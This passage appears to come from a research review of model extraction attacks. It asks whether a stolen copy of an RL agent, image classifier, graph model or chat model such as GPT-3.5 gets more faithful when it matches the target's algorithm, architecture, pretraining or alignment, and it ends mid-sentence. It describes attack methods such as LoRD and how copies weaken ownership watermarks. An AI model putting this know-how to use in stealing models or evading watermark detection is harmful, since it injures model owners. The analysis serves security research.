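To compare behaviour, Chen and colleagues gave two models the same states, sampled 100 actions from each, and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of actions. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Chen and colleagues also compared the target with itself, because two samples from the same random policy will differ slightly.

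A PPO copy of a PPO target matched the target nearly as well as the target matched itself, with a divergence below 0.05 on 97% of states. That limit is fairly loose. If the target pushes left half the time in some state and the copy does so 65% of the time, the divergence is still below 0.05. The DQN copy was also close to its target on most states.

An agent trained from scratch with the target's algorithm often acted very differently from the target. Many extraction studies lack this independent baseline, which shows that the copies resembled the target because they imitated it, not merely because they shared its algorithm. But Chen and colleagues did not measure how closely a copy trained with a different algorithm resembled the target, so the test can't show whether matching the algorithm made a copy more faithful.

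Matched copies also failed to reproduce behaviour outside normal play. Chen and colleagues copied PPO, A2C and DQN agents trained with a watermark, a secret sequence of unusual states in which the agent takes prescribed actions. An owner can use the sequence to identify a stolen copy. Copies trained with the same algorithm as their targets performed as well as them in the normal game but did not reproduce the watermark, whose states were absent from the recordings.

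### Separating the match from the method

A better experiment would pair each kind of target with each kind of copy, for instance using PPO and ACER with networks of the same shape. Every copy would get the same recordings, the same number of attempts and equally careful tuning. The researchers would then compare the copy's actions with the target's, both in states that the target visits and in states that only the copy reaches. Suppose the agreement came out as follows (the figures are invented):

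| Copy trained with | PPO target | ACER target |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95% | 93% |
| ACER | 88% | 86% |

PPO copies agree with both targets seven points more than ACER copies do, and matched and mismatched pairs both average 90.5%, so matching contributes nothing here. Testing only the PPO target would have made the seven-point gap look like an effect of matching. If the ACER copy had instead agreed with the ACER target 94% of the time, matched pairs would have averaged four points more than mismatched ones.

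Any such gap would be easier to explain with an independent baseline for each algorithm and a set of copies made by behavioural cloning. Behavioural cloning needs no reinforcement-learning algorithm, so those copies would show whether the gap is specific to GAIL.

### Copying an agent without its algorithm

Other work on imitating agents does not include this experiment, but it gives little reason to think that an attacker needs the target's algorithm. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019), Behzadan and Hsu used a single value-based method, a relative of DQN, to imitate DQN, A2C and PPO agents on Cart-Pole. Their work predates the attack by Chen and colleagues, who present theirs as the first extraction attack on a deep reinforcement-learning agent.

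Behzadan and Hsu judged their copies by using them to plan interference with the targets' observations, in games of up to 500 steps, and did not report fidelity. With copies made from 5,000 recorded steps, the interference lowered the score of each kind of target by about 490 points, so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have revealed a difference. With 1,000 steps, the loss was 486 points for the DQN target, 487 for A2C and 478 for PPO. The copy of the DQN target, the closest match, was no more useful than the copy of the A2C target.

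In a much larger comparison, Orsini and colleagues trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, mostly controlling simulated robots, and varied more than 50 choices, including the algorithm that trained the imitator. In half of the tasks, the imitators copied an agent trained with an algorithm called SAC. If using the same algorithm as the target helped much, SAC imitators should have had an advantage on those tasks. Overall, SAC did about as well as TD3 and D4PG, two other algorithms that reuse old experience, while PPO needed far more practice in the environment to reach the same level.

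This comparison is a limited test of matching because Orsini and colleagues measured reward, not fidelity, and an average over all ten tasks could hide a small advantage for SAC in five of them. But it does show that one generator can be worse than others for reasons unrelated to the target. Such comparisons often leave out details like how the imitator's inputs were rescaled, yet here that choice frequently affected performance more than the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm.

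Several more recent studies copy agents using supervised learning alone. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026), an attacker copies a traffic-light controller trained with reinforcement learning. The copy chose the same signal as the controller about 99% of the time when the attacker could see the whole junction, and about 79% when they could see only their own approach road. Using the same learning algorithm as the controller could have raised the full-view figure by at most about one percentage point, whereas restricting the view lowered agreement by about 20 points.

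Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, used supervised learning to turn DQN, A2C and PPO agents into models people can read. They recorded 1,000 games per environment and fitted decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression to the agents' choices. The trees generally did best and linear regression usually did worst, although all three learned from the same recordings. This suggests that a surrogate's model class matters, as it did in principle for Cart-Pole's DQN agents. It also suggests that a tree can be useful without sharing the target's model class or learning algorithm. The surrogates had an easier task than an attacker would, because a neural network had already reduced each screen to 16 features. One A2C agent took the same action throughout its recorded games of Ms. Pac-Man, so any surrogate could have copied it.

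Better recordings can also reduce the errors that build up when a copy acts on its own. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) copied agents trained with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm, into small sets of rules. They queried each agent on slightly altered versions of the states it had visited. They also let the copy act, queried the agent on the states the copy reached, and added the agent's responses to the training data. The rules performed well on nine control tasks. An attacker who can only watch an agent in normal use could not make these extra queries.

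An attacker may not know which states the target normally encounters. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack for this case, called Stealthy Imitation, which estimates where the target and the copy disagree and uses the estimates to move its queries towards the target's usual states. The attack trains the copy by behavioural cloning rather than reinforcement learning, so it does not match the target's learning algorithm.

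Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, designed an attack that relies on knowledge of the training objective instead of the training algorithm. The attacker does not know the optimiser, starting weights, learning rate or stopping rule, but does know the network's architecture and has an imperfect estimate of the reward that each set of weights would earn. Sajid and colleagues assume that training ends at a peak of the reward function, where no small change to the weights would increase the reward. The attacker searches for all such peaks in advance, treats each as a candidate policy, and then uses observations of the target to narrow the list.

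If the search finds every peak, one candidate's weights must be close to the target's, whichever optimiser the owner used. Let ψ be the largest difference in actions that the attacker will accept, and G the most that actions can change per unit change in the weights. A candidate within ψ/G of the target's weights then acts within ψ of the target in every state, including states the attacker has never observed.

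The guarantee holds only if training has reached a peak, but owners often stop earlier. The search is also feasible only for very small networks, because it evaluates weights on a grid. A Cart-Pole policy with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,610 weights, so trying two values for each would require testing 2⁴⁶¹⁰ combinations.

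## Does it help to know a classifier's architecture or pretraining?

An attacker who can query a classifier with real photographs gains little from knowing its architecture. In the largest comparison, the best surrogate for a small target was a bigger network of a different design. Matching the architecture seems to matter more when the attacker can query only with synthetic images. The evidence for matching the target's pretraining is somewhat better than for matching its architecture alone.

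### Three targets and three surrogates

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues trained three targets on CIFAR-10. One was a SimpleNet with about 5 million weights, and the other two were ResNet-34 networks with about 21 million each. The SimpleNet and one ResNet-34 started from random weights, and the other ResNet-34 started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The targets returned only labels. The researchers attacked each target 180 times, once for each combination of three surrogate architectures, three sources of query images, five query budgets and four ways of choosing queries.

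The table shows fidelity on 10,000 test images after 45,000 queries with CIFAR-10 training images. The figures in brackets, calculated from the published results, are the share of the target's mistakes that the surrogate repeated.

| Surrogate | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 90.61% (43.6%) | 91.41% (48.0%) | 90.33% (43.7%) |
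| ResNet-18, pretrained | 91.71% (22.7%) | 93.40% (29.9%) | 95.44% (43.7%) |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 91.95% (19.4%) | 93.50% (21.1%) | 96.84% (51.4%) |

A ResNet-34 copied the SimpleNet target most closely, and another SimpleNet copied it least closely. But only the ResNet surrogates were pretrained, so this doesn't show that their architecture was better. Pretraining probably explains much of the gap when there were few queries. With 1,000 queries, or about 100 images per class, the SimpleNet surrogate reached 50.39% fidelity to the SimpleNet target, while the ResNet-18 reached 81.31%.

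Comparing the two ResNet surrogates avoids this problem, because both were pretrained. Against the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch, the ResNet-34 surrogate was 3.8 points behind the ResNet-18 at 1,000 queries, level with it at 20,000, and 0.1 points ahead at 45,000, a difference of ten test images. An attacker who matched the target's architecture would usually have done slightly worse. The ResNet-34 surrogate also went from behind to slightly ahead against the SimpleNet target, which neither surrogate resembles, so its small lead against the ResNet-34 target at the largest budget is not evidence that matching the architecture helps.

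The ResNet-34 surrogate matched the pretrained ResNet-34 target in both architecture and pretraining, and at 45,000 queries its agreement with the target was 1.4 points higher than the ResNet-18 surrogate's. Images that target and surrogate both classified correctly accounted for 1.2 points of that lead. The ResNet-34 surrogate was 1.1 points more accurate than the ResNet-18, which raises its agreement with a target that is nearly always right.

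Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a surrogate should suit the attacker's data rather than resemble the target. More than ten earlier studies had compared surrogate architectures, and most concluded that the surrogate should be at least as complex as the target. But the target's owner may have chosen a much larger network than the task needs. They suggest that a better guide is how well a candidate surrogate learns the original task from correct labels. By that measure, more queries or harder images would justify a larger surrogate.

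Their other query images mostly fit this view. With small sets of artificial images, which were easier to classify than CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 copied every target better than ResNet-34. With photographs from CINIC-10, a harder set with the same ten classes, ResNet-34 usually did better, but this depended on the target. It beat ResNet-18 in nine of ten comparisons when copying the ResNet-34 targets, but in only two of five when copying the SimpleNet. This could be a small benefit from matching the architecture. If so, it had faded by 45,000 queries, when ResNet-34 led by about 0.6 points on both of the targets trained from scratch.

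Most of the attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used a surrogate with a different architecture from the target's, and the reviewers take this as a sign that knowing the architecture is not crucial. These attacks show that an attacker can manage without knowing it, but not how much more closely a surrogate with the same architecture would have copied the target.

### Correct answers and mistakes

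The columns of the table differ partly because the targets differ in accuracy. The SimpleNet target was right on 91.76% of test images, the ResNet-34 trained from scratch on 93.61%, and the pretrained ResNet-34 on 97.14%. Surrogates with the same architecture as their targets reproduced 95% to 98% of the targets' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes, so a target that makes fewer mistakes is easier to copy.

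The ResNet-34 surrogate reproduced 98.4% of the correct answers and 21.1% of the mistakes of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, which gives a fidelity of 93.5%. If the target's accuracy had risen to 97.14% while those two rates stayed the same, fidelity would have been 96.2%. The same surrogate's actual fidelity to the pretrained target was 96.8%. A more accurate target can therefore explain most of the improvement in the fully matched pair, leaving about 0.6 points for shared pretraining or anything else.

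Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that the randomness of training mainly affects how well a surrogate learns the target's mistakes. Fidelity can exceed the target's accuracy, although they describe that accuracy as a limit. A perfect copy of a target that is right 80% of the time would have 100% fidelity, and in their results the ResNet-34 copy agreed with the SimpleNet target on 91.95% of images, slightly more than the target got right.

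A surrogate with higher overall fidelity can still copy fewer of the target's mistakes, which matters for reconnaissance. The SimpleNet target made 824 mistakes on the test images. The SimpleNet surrogate repeated 359 of them, while the ResNet-34 surrogate repeated only 160 despite its higher fidelity. The ResNet-34 surrogate was 96.29% accurate, 4.5 points better than the target.

The SimpleNet surrogate's matching architecture may not explain why it repeated a larger share of its target's mistakes. It repeated an even larger share, 48.0%, of the mistakes of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. It also made far more mistakes than the ResNet surrogates did, so more of them were bound to coincide with the target's.

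Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that training strategy is responsible instead. The pretrained ResNet-34 surrogate repeated 51.4% of the pretrained ResNet-34 target's mistakes, but only 21.1% of the mistakes made by the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch. Both targets have the surrogate's architecture, so architecture cannot explain the gap. Part of the gap may arise because a very accurate target fails only on the hardest images, which other models also get wrong. But the SimpleNet surrogate, which was not pretrained, repeated a slightly smaller share of the pretrained target's mistakes than of the other target's, so image difficulty is probably not the whole explanation.

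The results lack a baseline trained without the targets' answers. The queries were images of the kind the targets had trained on, and a target's answers to such images are usually the correct labels. A pretrained ResNet-34 trained on the correct labels might therefore have repeated nearly as many of the targets' mistakes.

### Matching the pretraining

The strongest results on pretraining come from artificial queries. Oliynyk and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make 50,000 pictures from short descriptions of the ten classes, with 45,000 for training and 5,000 for validation. A SimpleNet surrogate trained from scratch on a target's labels for these pictures reached 68.35% fidelity when the target was a SimpleNet, 68.34% when it was a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and only 51.01% when it was a pretrained ResNet-34. They conclude that an attacker benefits from following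 the target's training strategy.

The next table compares the two ResNet-34 targets, which have the same architecture but different starting weights. Every surrogate made 45,000 queries.

| Query images | SimpleNet surrogate, target from scratch | SimpleNet surrogate, pretrained target | ResNet-34 surrogate, target from scratch | ResNet-34 surrogate, pretrained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.41% | 90.33% | 93.50% | 96.84% |
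| CINIC-10 | 85.98% | 81.73% | 90.26% | 93.25% |
| Artificial | 68.34% | 51.01% | 77.44% | 76.38% |

When the queries were photographs, each surrogate more closely copied the target that shared its training strategy. The SimpleNet surrogate's loss on the pretrained target grew from 1.1 points with CIFAR-10 queries to 4.3 with CINIC-10 and 17.3 with artificial images. This is roughly what the linear examples predict, since a matched recipe helps most on inputs that the queries don't cover, and all these surrogates were tested on CIFAR-10 photographs.

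The results with artificial images also show a weakness in the advice to follow the target's strategy. Even with matched pretraining, the pretrained ResNet-34 surrogate copied the pretrained target slightly worse than it copied the other one. For targets trained from scratch, the advice is to train the surrogate from scratch, but the pretrained ResNet surrogates copied both of these targets much better than the SimpleNet surrogate did. On the SimpleNet target, they reached 78.78% and 80.88%, while the SimpleNet surrogate reached 68.35%.

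For an attacker choosing among these three surrogates, a pretrained one was the best choice in every case. The experiments don't show whether pretraining or architecture made it better, because they included no ResNet surrogate trained from scratch and no pretrained SimpleNet. The SimpleNet did poorly on the pretrained target, which could also be because a small network can't learn that target's function well, whatever weights it starts from.

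Two earlier studies that Oliynyk and colleagues discuss suggest the same conclusion but are no easier to interpret. Atli and colleagues, who used only pretrained surrogates, found targets trained from scratch harder to steal than pretrained ones. In the other study, surrogates did much worse without pretrained weights, but the pretraining data overlapped with the target's training data, so the pretrained surrogates had already learned some of what the target had learned.

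### Matched architectures and invented queries

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, found a much clearer benefit from matching the architecture. They attacked each of three CIFAR-10 targets (a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a DenseNet-121) with surrogates of all three architectures. The surrogate with the target's own architecture was the most accurate in every case, so the pattern cannot come from one architecture being a better learner in general.

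The attack had no real images. Instead, it trained a second network, the generator, to produce inputs on which the surrogate and target disagreed, and used these as queries. It made 20 million queries and received the target's full probabilities, whereas Oliynyk and colleagues allowed at most 45,000 queries and returned only labels.

The targets were also unusual because Cheng and colleagues had trained them, as part of a defence, to resist a simulated attacker with the target's own architecture. This training should have hurt matched surrogates most, which makes their success more striking. But changing the surrogate's architecture may have a different effect with ordinary targets, which aren't trained to resist copying.

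Cheng and colleagues also attacked targets trained without this defence. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the target was a ResNet-34. None of the surrogates had the same architecture, though the ResNet-18 was a smaller network of the same family. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, probabilities | CIFAR-10, labels | CIFAR-100, probabilities | CIFAR-100, labels |
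|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.36% | 84.67% | 58.72% | 72.57% |
| MobileNetV2 | 75.23% | 79.28% | 28.36% | 62.71% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.89% | 68.87% | 27.28% | 63.58% |

With probabilities on CIFAR-10, the accuracies alone show that the ResNet-18 copy had the highest fidelity, meaning that it agreed with the target on the most images. The target was 94.91% accurate and the ResNet-18 copy 87.36%, so both were right, and therefore agreed, on at least 94.91 + 87.36 − 100 = 82.3% of images. The MobileNetV2 copy was 19.7 points less accurate than the target, so the two disagreed on at least 19.7% of images and agreed on at most 80.3%. By the same reasoning, the DenseNet-121 copy agreed with the target on at most 79.0%.

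Only one target architecture was tested, though, so it is unclear whether the ResNet-18 did best because it belonged to the target's family or because it suited the attack. The CIFAR-100 results suggest that the attack matters a great deal. The label-only attack produced more accurate copies from 10 million queries than the other attack produced from 200 million queries with full probabilities. It also had a smaller gap between ResNet-18 and the other two designs, about 9 to 10 points instead of 30 to 31.

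On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ordinary target was a small network called LeNet-5, and the surrogate with the same architecture did best. It was 98.76% accurate, compared with 96.65% and 94.62% for two reduced versions of LeNet-5. But it was also the largest surrogate, so size could explain its lead.

In this kind of attack, the generator adapts its queries to the surrogate, so a surrogate that learns poorly may also receive less useful queries. In the comparisons above, Oliynyk and colleagues instead gave every surrogate images chosen independently of its architecture.

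### Graph models

In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a surrogate from the target's family copied more faithfully but was less accurate. The target, GraphCLIP, classifies items in networks, such as research papers that cite one another. For each item it returns an embedding, a list of numbers, which the user compares with the embeddings of descriptions of the possible classes. GraphCLIP is a graph transformer, which can relate items that are far apart in the network. As surrogates, the attackers tried a smaller graph transformer called GPS and two simpler designs, GAT and GCN, that pass information only between neighbours.

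When the attackers queried GraphCLIP with the graphs it was pretrained on, the surrogate that shared its GPS architecture averaged 85.8% fidelity over seven test graphs, compared with 83.0% for GAT and 80.2% for GCN. But the GPS surrogate's accuracy averaged only 58.1%, while GAT and GCN reached 62.0% and 61.8%, close to the target's 62.4%. If only accuracy were measured, matching the architecture would appear to hurt.

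GPS's lead in fidelity generally grew when the queries were less like the target's pretraining data. When the attackers had to fill in the features of most items in their query graphs, GPS was the most faithful surrogate on all seven test graphs and led GAT by an average of 6.3 points. When they queried with different public graphs, GPS led GAT by 4.2 points and GCN by 15.0.

Matching the target's architecture did not always help when queries were limited. After 1,000 queries drawn from a large network of research papers, GPS averaged 86.2% fidelity on three academic test graphs and GAT averaged 82.9%. But after 1,000 queries from PubMed, a network of medical papers, GPS reached only 59.2% on Cora, one of those test graphs, while GAT reached 74.8%. GPS, the larger surrogate, may have learned patterns specific to PubMed that did not apply to Cora.

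Xu and colleagues did not separate the effect of matching the target's architecture family from the effect of surrogate size. The GPS surrogate had 11.1 million weights, nearly four times as many as GAT and almost twelve times as many as GCN. The researchers also attacked only one target, so GPS might have copied a target of any architecture more faithfully than the other two surrogates.

### Spiking networks

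Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, kept the surrogate the same and changed the target. One target was an ordinary convolutional network with the same architecture as the surrogate. The other was a spiking network, whose later layers communicate in brief pulses over ten time steps. Both targets had the same convolutional layers and returned only labels. They compared the targets under four attacks on three sets of images, with a budget of 102,400 queries.

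On ordinary test images, the mismatch made almost no difference. Fidelity to the spiking target was on average 1.7 points higher than fidelity to the ordinary one. It was more than two points lower in only two of the twelve comparisons, both on handwritten digits, where one attack reached 90.3% fidelity to the spiking target and 96.1% to the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, no surrogate agreed with either target on more than 38.2% of test images, so those results are weak evidence of how the mismatch affects good copies.

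On random noise, fidelity to the spiking target was 19.1 points lower on average. This gap may not reflect the benefit of a full match that Jagielski and colleagues found on noise, because the spiking target turns each image into random pulses. It can therefore give different outputs for the same input, which limits how often any surrogate can agree with it.

Moshruba and Parsa therefore repeated each query 25 times to estimate the highest fidelity that any surrogate could be expected to reach. For random noise, this maximum was between 54.7% and 83.9%, depending on the dataset. After dividing by it, the average deficit shrank from 19.1 points to 3.9. The deficit remained large on CIFAR-10, where three of the four attacks reached 33% to 41% of the maximum for the spiking target and 60% to 65% for the ordinary one.

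Inconsistent answers are less likely to explain the gap on handwritten digits, since the spiking target answered those test images consistently 99.7% of the time. Taking the most common answer from five queries per image did not close the gap either. The difference in architecture could be the cause, or the spiking target could be harder for any surrogate to learn. Testing a spiking surrogate against both targets would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

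### Why the results differ

The table shows the effect of a match in the main comparisons. A positive figure means that the matched surrogate or pair did better.

| Study | What matched | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliynyk and colleagues, photographs | ResNet-34 architecture, compared with ResNet-18 | Fidelity | −3.8 points at 1,000 queries, +0.1 at 45,000 |
| Oliynyk and colleagues, photographs | SimpleNet architecture and training from scratch, compared with a pretrained ResNet-34 | Fidelity | −1.3 points |
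| Oliynyk and colleagues, artificial images | Training from scratch, for a SimpleNet copying two ResNet-34 targets | Fidelity | +17.3 points |
| Cheng and colleagues, three defended targets | Exact architecture | Accuracy | Matched copy best for every target |
| Cheng and colleagues, ordinary ResNet-34 target | ResNet family, with probabilities on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | +12.1 and +13.5 points |
| Xu and colleagues | Graph-transformer family, compared with GAT | Fidelity and accuracy | +2.9 points in fidelity, −3.9 in accuracy |
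| Moshruba and Parsa | Ordinary target, compared with a spiking one | Fidelity | −1.7 points on test images, +3.9 on noise after correction |

Several conditions differ between rows, so the figures can't be compared as estimates of the same effect. For this reason, *SoK* does not rank extraction methods across papers. Papers even differ in what they count as "matched". In the 47 papers on image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues surveyed in *I Stolenly Swear*, ResNet-18 was the most common surrogate for a ResNet-34 target. The survey counts that pair as a mismatch, but Cheng and colleagues use it as the family match in their comparison.

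The source of the queries probably explains most of the disagreement. When an attacker queries with photographs like those the target will classify, the target's answers determine most of the behaviour that the test measures, so how the surrogate is built and trained makes little difference. Artificial images determine less of that behaviour, and both of the large gaps in the table come from attacks that used them. The source also matters more than the choice between similar architectures. With the ResNet-34 trained from scratch as the target, replacing CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial images lowered a ResNet-18 surrogate's fidelity from 93.40% to 77.28%, while replacing the ResNet-18 with a ResNet-34 changed it by 0.1 points.

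Cheng and colleagues found the clearest architecture effect even though they used over 400 times as many queries as Oliynyk and colleagues. More queries should make a match less valuable, as they did in the linear examples. A likely reason for the difference is that more queries help only if they provide new information, and millions of invented images may still lack features that matter in photographs.

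Probabilities give the surrogate more to learn from than labels do, which could make up for a mismatch with the target. But they are also harder to fit closely, which might favour the target's own architecture. None of these studies distinguishes between the two possibilities, because the attacks that used probabilities also differed in other ways from those that used labels.

The choice of measure can reverse a result, as it did for the graph models. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers in *Attackers Can Do Better*, and 26 of them reported accuracy without fidelity. Accuracy especially favours a capable surrogate, which may correct the target's mistakes. Capacity also raises fidelity when the target is usually right, so a large mismatched surrogate can score higher than a small matched one without learning anything more specific about the target.

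An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can train several surrogates and keep the one that agrees best with the target on queries held back from training. This works only if those queries resemble the inputs the attacker cares about. A ResNet-18 copy of the pretrained ResNet-34 target, trained on artificial images, agreed with it on 97.50% of the artificial images held back for testing, but on only 74.00% of real CIFAR-10 photographs. The same type of surrogate agreed with the SimpleNet target on fewer of the held-back images (90.80%) but more of the photographs (78.78%).

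## Does it help to copy how a language model was aligned?

Someone copying a chat model usually skips the last stage of the target's training, in which the model learns what kinds of reply people prefer. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) argue in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* that skipping it wastes queries. Their attack, LoRD, imitates this stage and did better than ordinary copying on translation and question answering, but not on summarisation. Their experiments don't show that the gains came from resembling the target's training.

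### How developers train a chat model

Developers train a chat model in three stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate examples of good replies. The third stage is often *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they would prefer. The chat model then writes its own replies, and training adjusts it to maximise

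expected reward − β × (divergence from the model before this stage)

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the penalty for moving them. Liang and colleagues use "alignment" to mean this third stage.

An attacker can download an open model that someone else has pretrained, so they only have to choose how to fine-tune it. Most use supervised fine-tuning alone, which *SODA* (2026) describes as the de facto baseline for copying models that return only text. The attacker collects the target's replies to a set of prompts and makes them more likely by minimising

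loss = −Σ log P(target's reply | prompt)

### How LoRD works

A LoRD attacker sends each prompt to the target once and keeps the reply. Training then runs in rounds. In each round, the surrogate writes two replies of its own to every prompt, and in the next round LoRD calculates how much the probability of each has changed:

Δ = log P(reply) now − log P(reply) before

LoRD treats the reply with the higher Δ as the preferred one. Training pulls the surrogate towards the target's reply, so a reply that became more likely during training is presumably similar to the target's. If the preferred reply has a probability below 0.8 and a Δ below −0.1, LoRD uses the target's reply instead.

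Write y⁺ for the preferred reply, y⁻ for the other one and y* for the target's. The loss has two parts:

loss = log[P(y⁻) / P(y⁺)] + clip(log[P(y⁻) / P(y*)])

The first part makes the surrogate favour y⁺ over y⁻. The second makes it favour the target's reply over y⁻, and the clip function limits how much this part can contribute.

Suppose the surrogate has written two translations of a sentence. The probability of the first has risen from 2% to 3% (Δ = 0.41), and the probability of the second has fallen from 5% to 4% (Δ = −0.22). LoRD treats the first as the preferred translation, even though the surrogate still gives the second a higher probability.

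Without the second part of the loss, training would reinforce the surrogate's own drift, using almost no information from the target. When Liang and colleagues removed that part, training did not converge.

### What the theory claims

Liang and colleagues claim in Proposition 1 that LoRD's objective is consistent with alignment training and that supervised fine-tuning's is not. Both LoRD and RLHF widen the gap between the probabilities of a preferred and a rejected reply, whereas supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of the target's reply. But LoRD resembles RLHF only in form, since it has no reward model or human judgements and doesn't reproduce whichever algorithm the target's developer used.

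According to Proposition 2, if the loss falls to zero, the surrogate's distribution of replies approaches the target's, whether the attacker uses LoRD, supervised fine-tuning or distillation from the target's probabilities. At best, therefore, LoRD copies the target no more closely than the other methods do. Liang and colleagues argue separately that LoRD needs fewer queries.

The proof of Proposition 2 covers less than the proposition suggests. The supervised loss reaches zero only if the surrogate gives the target's reply with certainty, which is correct only if the target always gives the same reply. If the target answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, supervised fine-tuning on enough samples would still teach the surrogate those proportions, but the proof doesn't show that LoRD would. Liang and colleagues also note that LoRD can't reach zero loss.

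They compare how many queries it would take to cover every possible text. With a vocabulary of V tokens, prompts of length N and replies of length M, they estimate that supervised fine-tuning needs about V^N × V^M queries. Their figure for LoRD is V^N × C, where C is a constant, because its surrogate explores possible replies by itself. No attacker sends close to either number of queries. A pretrained model can generalise from a handful of examples whichever loss it uses, so the formulas are little help in estimating the saving in practice.

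### LoRD compared with supervised fine-tuning

Liang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to copy GPT-3.5-turbo, a much larger OpenAI chat model. The table shows averages over five runs, with 16 queries for each translation task and 64 for each of the others. Scores for the two question-answering tasks (PiQA and TruthfulQA) are accuracy. Scores for the rest are Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference text.

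| Task | Target | Llama before copying | Supervised copy | LoRD copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 60.4 | 34.8 | 52.6 | 53.8 |
| German to English | 65.2 | 35.9 | 57.3 | 58.9 |
| Finnish to English | 55.7 | 32.0 | 44.9 | 48.5 |
| Database queries (WikiSQL) | 59.7 | 33.2 | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| Database queries (Spider) | 21.8 | 12.7 | 14.3 | 18.8 |
| Describing data (E2E NLG) | 51.4 | 35.9 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
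| Sentences from given words (CommonGen) | 36.1 | 21.6 | 35.1 | 34.6 |
| Summaries (TLDR) | 18.4 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 18.0 |
| Summaries (CNN Daily Mail) | 28.2 | 18.8 | 19.3 | 19.1 |
| Summaries (SamSum) | 31.6 | 25.5 | 31.0 | 30.2 |
| Physical common sense (PiQA) | 82.8 | 62.2 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 41.4 | 39.1 | 38.1 | 40.8 |

LoRD did better than supervised fine-tuning on seven tasks and worse on five. Liang and colleagues say that LoRD consistently wins, but concede that some tasks, such as summarisation, show no statistical difference. Several of LoRD's leads are small compared with the variation between runs. On TruthfulQA, the supervised copy's accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 points. The Finnish, Spider and PiQA results are better evidence for LoRD.

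On PiQA, Liang and colleagues also varied the number of queries. LoRD stopped improving after about 87% fewer queries than supervised fine-tuning, or about 13 for every 100. This is the most direct support for the claim that LoRD saves queries, but it comes from one task.

All these scores compare the copies' answers with the correct answers, not with the target's. Liang and colleagues define fidelity as the copy's score divided by the target's. On PiQA, LoRD's fidelity is 0.95 because the copy's accuracy is 78.5% and the target's is 82.8%, but two models with those accuracies could agree on as few as 61.3% of questions.

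A smaller test compared the models' probabilities for up to five candidate tokens at each position. On new examples, LoRD and supervised fine-tuning brought the surrogate almost equally close to the target, with divergences of 0.033 and 0.032, down from 0.471 before copying. On the training examples, the supervised copy was closer. LoRD's ranking of the candidates on new examples was more like the target's, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.27 for supervised fine-tuning. But the surrogate, Llama, already had a correlation of 0.68 with the target before any copying, so LoRD preserved an existing resemblance that supervised fine-tuning weakened.

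Matching the alignment stage should matter most for safety, if it matters at all. Liang and colleagues trained copies on prompts from two safety datasets and scored the copies' replies for toxicity, threats and similar faults. The copy trained with LoRD did better than the supervised one on eight of ten measures. On one dataset, toxicity fell from 14.2 to 8.3 with supervised fine-tuning and to 6.5 with LoRD. They don't report the target's scores, so lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean a closer match to the target.

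### Is the match responsible?

The main comparisons all use an aligned target, so they don't show whether LoRD does better because it matches how the target was aligned or because it is a better method in general. A better experiment would take one model before and after alignment and copy both versions with both methods. If LoRD's lead were the same for the unaligned version, matching would have contributed nothing. The experiments on game-playing agents have a similar limitation.

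One of Liang and colleagues' comparisons counts against the matching explanation. They had the target pick the better of the surrogate's two translations, then trained the surrogate on those choices with SimPO, an established preference-training method. This is closer to real alignment training than LoRD is, because the preferences come from outside the surrogate. Yet with 16 queries, the best SimPO copy scored 22.8 on BLEU-4, another measure of overlap with a reference translation, while LoRD scored 27.1. With 256 queries, SimPO's score fell to 5.0 or lower.

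Liang and colleagues say the likely reason is that choosing between two poor translations doesn't show the surrogate a good one. The target's judgements were also unreliable. It picked the first translation in only 84 of 255 cases, although the order was arbitrary. Preference training might work better with a better judge, but here learning from the target's own replies seems to have mattered more than resembling RLHF.

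Liang and colleagues also gave another target, Llama 3 70B, a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words. LoRD copies generally showed weaker traces of the watermark than supervised copies did, unless the loss put most of its weight on the target's reply. Weaker traces can help a thief avoid detection, but they also mean that the copy is less faithful to the target in this respect.

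### Learning from the surrogate's own replies

LoRD's gains could instead come from training the surrogate on text it wrote itself. A supervised copy is trained only on the target's text. When it makes a mistake in a reply, it has to continue from words the target might never have written. A cloned agent can stray into unfamiliar states in a similar way.

*On-policy distillation* is a more direct way to address this. The student writes a reply, and the teacher gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. The training signal for a token is

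log P(token) under the teacher − log P(token) under the student

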